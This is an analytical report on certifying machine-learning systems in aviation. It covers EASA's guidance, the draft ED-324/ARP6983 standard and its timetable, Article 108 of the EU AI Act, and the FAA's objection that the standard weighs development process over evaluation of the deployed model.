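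EASA defines explainability for end users as giving them understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how an application produces its results. A heat map of the pixels that influenced a network might help an engineer find a fault but would be of little use to a pilot with seconds to act. The EUROCAE–SAE committee raised explainability as a concern for both designers and end users in its first report, but its solution is not public.

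The information security report is also due at the end of 2026. In August 2025, its subgroup planned a gap analysis covering certification and maintenance for aircraft and air traffic systems. EASA already expects a security assessment in every trustworthiness analysis. Existing aviation practice is a starting point, but machine learning adds targets such as training data, which an attacker could corrupt long before the product reaches an aircraft.

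EUROCAE lists a reinforcement learning report on "considerations and gap analysis" for June 2027, a year after EASA proposed its own guidance. Nobody can yet compare finished requirements, because EASA may revise its text after consultation and the committee could use that text as a starting point. Two further reports, on use cases and supporting information, are due the same month. They could show developers how to apply the standard, but their titles do not suggest that they will fill the gap on ethics.

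### What the developer would still have to show

Even if the developer of Pai's taxi system followed the draft and had good evidence for the images, the trained network and its implementation, EASA's guidance would still require a concept of operations, a list of users and their tasks, and a classification by AI Level. The developer would also need to support a generalisation bound under LM-04. Thousands of similar video frames from a few airports would be weak evidence for the bound, because the frames are not independent.

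The human factors evidence would need to show that the crew could understand the cockpit warning in time to stop, recognise a false alarm, and know when glare had made the camera unreliable. The developer would also have to decide what the system records, so that the operator could notice missed signs at a particular airport and investigators could reconstruct an incident. If the team could not explain some of the network's errors, EASA would expect measures to reduce the remaining risk, which might include restricting the airports where crews use the system.

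The safety and security assessments would extend work that aviation companies already do, but the ethics-based assessment would be less familiar. One of its more practical questions, for a taxi warning, would be whether pilots who rely on the system stop looking for the signs themselves.

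## Whether and when EASA will recognise the standard

EASA has not recognised ED-324 / ARP6983 as an acceptable means of compliance (AMC), and it will have no final text to recognise until the committee publishes the standard. Claims that regulators support the standard therefore refer only to EASA's participation in the committee or its agreement with some of the committee's findings.

### Participation, endorsement and recognition

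EASA's participation in the committee's work is well documented. The agenda that EASA (2025) published for its AI Days conference that August also included a short talk on the committee by its co-chair, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, followed by an update on RMT.0742, EASA's rulemaking task on AI, from the agency's project manager. Each side evidently knows the other's plans, but including the talk does not commit EASA to recognising the standard.

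According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both endorsed the concerns in the committee's first report. This means they agree that existing standards do not suffice for machine learning, but not necessarily that the draft solves the problem. The president's report in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* blurs this distinction. It picks out ED-324 as one of two highlights among almost 150 standards in development, then refers to "recognition by regulators and industry alike". Because ED-324 is still a draft, that recognition can only mean goodwill.

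EASA would formally recognise the standard by issuing a decision that names it in an acceptable means of compliance, as it did with the software standard ED-12C. EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, has an obvious place for such a reference, since its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), covers detailed specifications with "associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". However, EASA's summary of the proposal mentions no industry standard. Neither do the terms of reference for RMT.0742, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which base the work on Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper. EASA's September 2026 paper for aviation authorities describes the agency's proposal, guidance and research but does not mention ED-324.

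These documents are short, so the omission is weak evidence. The reliance on the Concept Paper matters more, because EASA already has its own objectives and early descriptions of suitable evidence and can write a first set of AMC without the committee.

### The conditions attributed to EASA

Bezzecchi and colleagues report three points that EASA expects the committee to respect if the standard is to gain recognition:

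- The standard must continue to apply to both product certification and ATM/ANS (air traffic management and air navigation services).
- It must keep its end-to-end technical scope for ML constituents and models.
- Its content must reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from multiple use cases and from experience in research, innovation and certification projects.

The authors work in industry and cite no EASA document for this list. None of the EASA documents described above lists these conditions. EASA's representatives could have stated them in committee meetings, so the account is plausible, but it is second-hand. EASA could add or drop a condition without contradicting those documents.

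In the first two conditions, EASA asks the committee to maintain what is already in the draft, which suggests that EASA was satisfied with the draft's scope in 2025 and worried about cuts. The committee would not meet these conditions if it dropped air traffic systems to settle a disagreement, or if it stopped at the trained model and left deployment to other standards.

Outsiders will find the third condition harder to check. The natural evidence that the standard reflects varied practice would be the committee's separate report on use cases. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the report in the second quarter of 2026, at about the same time as the standard. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the report for June 2027, six months after its target for the standard. EASA's representatives can see the use cases in the meantime, but an applicant would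 have to trust that the committee had tested its objectives on enough different systems. Systems can raise quite different problems, as do a camera that detects signs and a network that estimates weight.

### Article 108 of the AI Act

EASA was also reportedly worried that the standard would come too late for RMT.0742. The time pressure comes from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic equipment. Article 108 instead brings the requirements in through existing aviation law by amending the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, which is the main EU law on aviation safety and the source of EASA's powers. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management,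 data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The phrase "take into account" gives EASA room to adapt. For example, EASA can turn a general duty of human oversight into a requirement for specific evidence about pilots or controllers. But it can't leave out a topic just because the industry standard doesn't cover it.

Article 108, as adopted in 2024, applies to the parts of the Basic Regulation on airworthiness, ATM/ANS and unmanned aircraft. This probably explains EASA's first condition, because a standard for airborne products alone would leave EASA without a matching method for a domain that the Act names. The terms of reference treat aerodromes and other areas separately, as domains that EASA also wants to open to AI.

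EASA divided RMT.0742 into four subtasks. It would first propose a general framework in response to the AI Act, then develop general AMC and guidance, then adapt the rules for the domains in Article 108, and finally adapt them for other domains. The AMC in the second subtask is the most natural place to cite ED-324. The later subtasks could add references for particular domains, such as aircraft design or air traffic systems.

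The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July. The full title of the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* names the Basic Regulation alongside the AI Act, so the Omnibus also amends aviation law directly.

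The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Neither date is a deadline for EASA to finish RMT.0742, because aviation receives the requirements through its own rules. In September, after the Omnibus had taken effect, EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the AI Act and aviation law. The postponement does make it less awkward for aviation's rules to arrive after 2026.

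### The two timetables

The committee and EASA have both been working through large consultations, and their calendars now overlap almost completely.

| Date | ED-324 / ARP6983 | EASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April 2025 | First SAE ballot ends, with about 1,800 comments | |
| 1 August 2025 | EUROCAE opens a 45-day consultation | |
| 10 November 2025 | | Publishes NPA 2025-07 |
| March 2026 | Planned date of the second SAE ballot | Comments on NPA 2025-07 close |
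| June 2026 | Publication target as of August 2025 | Publishes Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper |
| September 2026 | | Responses to comments on NPA 2025-07 still awaited |
| End of 2026 | Publication target as of October 2026 | Planned period for the second proposal |
| June 2027 | Targets for reports on use cases, supporting information and reinforcement learning | |

The committee's dates up to June 2026 come from the August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE. At that time, members were still working through the 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE had also opened the draft to a wider audience until mid-September, which would have brought in more comments. According to the slides, the schedule could change, and the target for the standard later slipped by six months.

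The new target of 31 December 2026 probably means "by the end of the year". EUROCAE lists the same day for its reports on human factors and information security. It also gives 31 December 2024 as the publication date of the committee's taxonomy, which the committee itself dates to 12 December. In late October, EUROCAE's page showed no scheduled meetings for the working group. A committee can ballot and publish without meeting, so it is hard to tell from the page how close the text was to completion.

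EASA's schedule has also moved, though less visibly. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described a three-month consultation, which would have ended in February 2026, and a second proposal planned for the same year. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA slides show RMT.0742 in a consolidation phase that runs from 2024 to 2027, so the agency still has some time under its own plan.

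If the standard were published by the end of 2026, EASA would therefore have the finished text while the rulemaking was still open, but little time to study it before issuing the second proposal. To cite the standard in that proposal, EASA would have to rely on a late draft or consult on an AMC whose central reference had only just been published.

EASA recognised ED-12C about twenty months after its publication. As a rough guide, if ED-324 is published at the end of 2026, the same interval would put recognition in August 2028. EASA could move faster this time because it already has a rulemaking task under way, whereas it didn't set the terms for the ED-12C task until six months after publication. It could also take longer, because ED-12C revised a method that certification staff had used for decades, while ED-324 would be the first edition of a new one.

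If the standard misses RMT.0742, EASA could still recognise it later, because EASA issues AMC itself and can add a standard without asking the Commission to change the underlying rule. But a late standard would have less influence. EASA would first publish AMC based on its own Concept Paper, and applicants would build their procedures around them. The committee's standard would then have to fit those procedures or offer enough of an advantage for companies to change them.

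### Certification in the meantime

Applicants do not have to wait for either text. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA handles early projects through special conditions and Certification Review Items, which record how EASA and the applicant resolve particular issues. EASA has issued a special condition on the trustworthiness of machine learning, SC-AI-01. It draws on the Concept Paper's objectives and anticipated means of compliance for the detailed evidence.

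EASA has used this route with several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers. Forecasts of a first approval have been optimistic. In October 2024, Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would enable certification of a Level 1 (assistance) system in 2025. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

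In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named the likely first product as runway overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work includes guidance, research and the rulemaking proposal, but no certified system. The list covers EASA's own publications and projects, so it might omit an approval. But EASA would have had good reason to tell an audience of aviation authorities about a first certification, so that certification is probably taking longer than forecast.

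The demonstrations at EASA's September conference show interest in the technology but are not approvals. Ryan reported that EASA had chosen 10 finalists, including a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, from 50 submissions to a competition. Attendees voted for the winners.

In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace have gone further with the network that recommends cruise levels. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The resulting issue paper sets out an agreed means of compliance, which a product still has to satisfy. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment.

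Delays on the interim route also affect the standard, because EASA's third condition is that the standard's content be based partly on experience from certification projects, and the committee can learn less from unfinished projects. Projects that do finish will have followed EASA's objectives, which makes the Concept Paper the working precedent in Europe whatever the committee publishes.

### The FAA's objection

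The FAA supports industry standards in principle, and its AI roadmap names them among its guiding principles. Its concern, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, is that ED-324 / ARP6983 stresses the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. Applied to the detector for "No Entry" signs, they would look roughly like this:

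| Characteristic | What it describes | Example for the sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How often the detector matches the labels |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What the detector does at night if it trained on daytime images |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | The miss rate on new images |
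| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far the true miss rate could be from the measured one |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Whether slight glare makes the detector lose a sign |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Whether the images include each permitted kind of airport and weather |

The objection has merit because a team can follow a careful process and still produce a poor model. Nobody can check a network's weights against requirements one by one, so the case for accepting a model has to rely more on measurements of the finished model.

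The case for a process standard starts from the limits of measurement. If a system runs for n hours without failing, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The usual limit for a minor failure condition on a large aeroplane is one in 1,000 hours, so showing that a system meets it would take about 3,000 failure-free hours. A major failure condition has a limit of one in 100,000 hours, which would take about 300,000. A catastrophic one has a limit of one in a billion, which would take about 3 billion, more than any test programme could provide. The more severe the failure, the more a developer has to rely on process evidence to fill the gap left by testing.

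By this reasoning, the FAA's approach works best at the low assurance levels, where the FAA has started using it, and the committee's approach becomes more necessary at higher levels. The draft goes no higher than IDAL C, in the middle of the range, where both kinds of evidence are useful.

Test data can also have the same fault as the training data. If the drone detector's test set had come from the same source as its training data, most of the objects in it would also have been near the centre, and a good score would have been little evidence that the detector could find drones at the edges. The developers caught the problem because their process required them to compare the data with the operating conditions. The FAA's data completeness characteristic addresses the same fault, which shows how hard it is to evaluate a model without examining how it was made.

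In slides presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE argued that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that system-level requirements guide performance and data quality as well as process. They described a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified".

That last point is the weakest part of the reply. A model with a permitted error rate will give some wrong answers even when it meets its requirements, so "correct" has to mean that errors stay within agreed limits. Showing this requires the statistical evidence that the FAA wants.

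The two sides may be closer in practice than the objection implies. The helicopter team that followed the draft produced much of the evidence on the FAA's list, from confidence limits to a comparison of the deployed model with the trained one. It's unclear from one project whether the draft requires all of this evidence or whether a conscientious team added some of it. If the committee explicitly required such evidence for the deployed model, it could address the FAA's objection and keep the end-to-end scope that EASA wants. If it cut the process objectives to satisfy the FAA, it could lose EASA's support.

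### The cost of two routes

If the authorities settle on different methods, applicants who sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of "dramatically increased costs" that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They give no figures, and as employees of manufacturers they have an interest in a single process. Higher costs are plausible, but the outcome may be less drastic because much of the evidence, such as test results and records of the data, could be used with both authorities.

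Retraining would create the most extra work. Suppose the FAA accepted the sign detector only after the developer had made it less sensitive to glare. The developer might do this by retraining the network, which would change its weights throughout. The earlier test results, robustness checks and comparisons with the deployed version would apply only to the old model, and the developer would have to repeat that work for EASA as well. With conventional software, engineers can often confine a change to a few modules and reuse the evidence for the rest.

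The existing safety agreement between the EU and the United States helps somewhat because it lets each authority rely on the other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that EASA and the FAA use it to agree on common special conditions and issue papers, and that they run joint pilot projects. Until then, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise developers to make ML components modular and to prepare for the stricter authority's requirement on each point.
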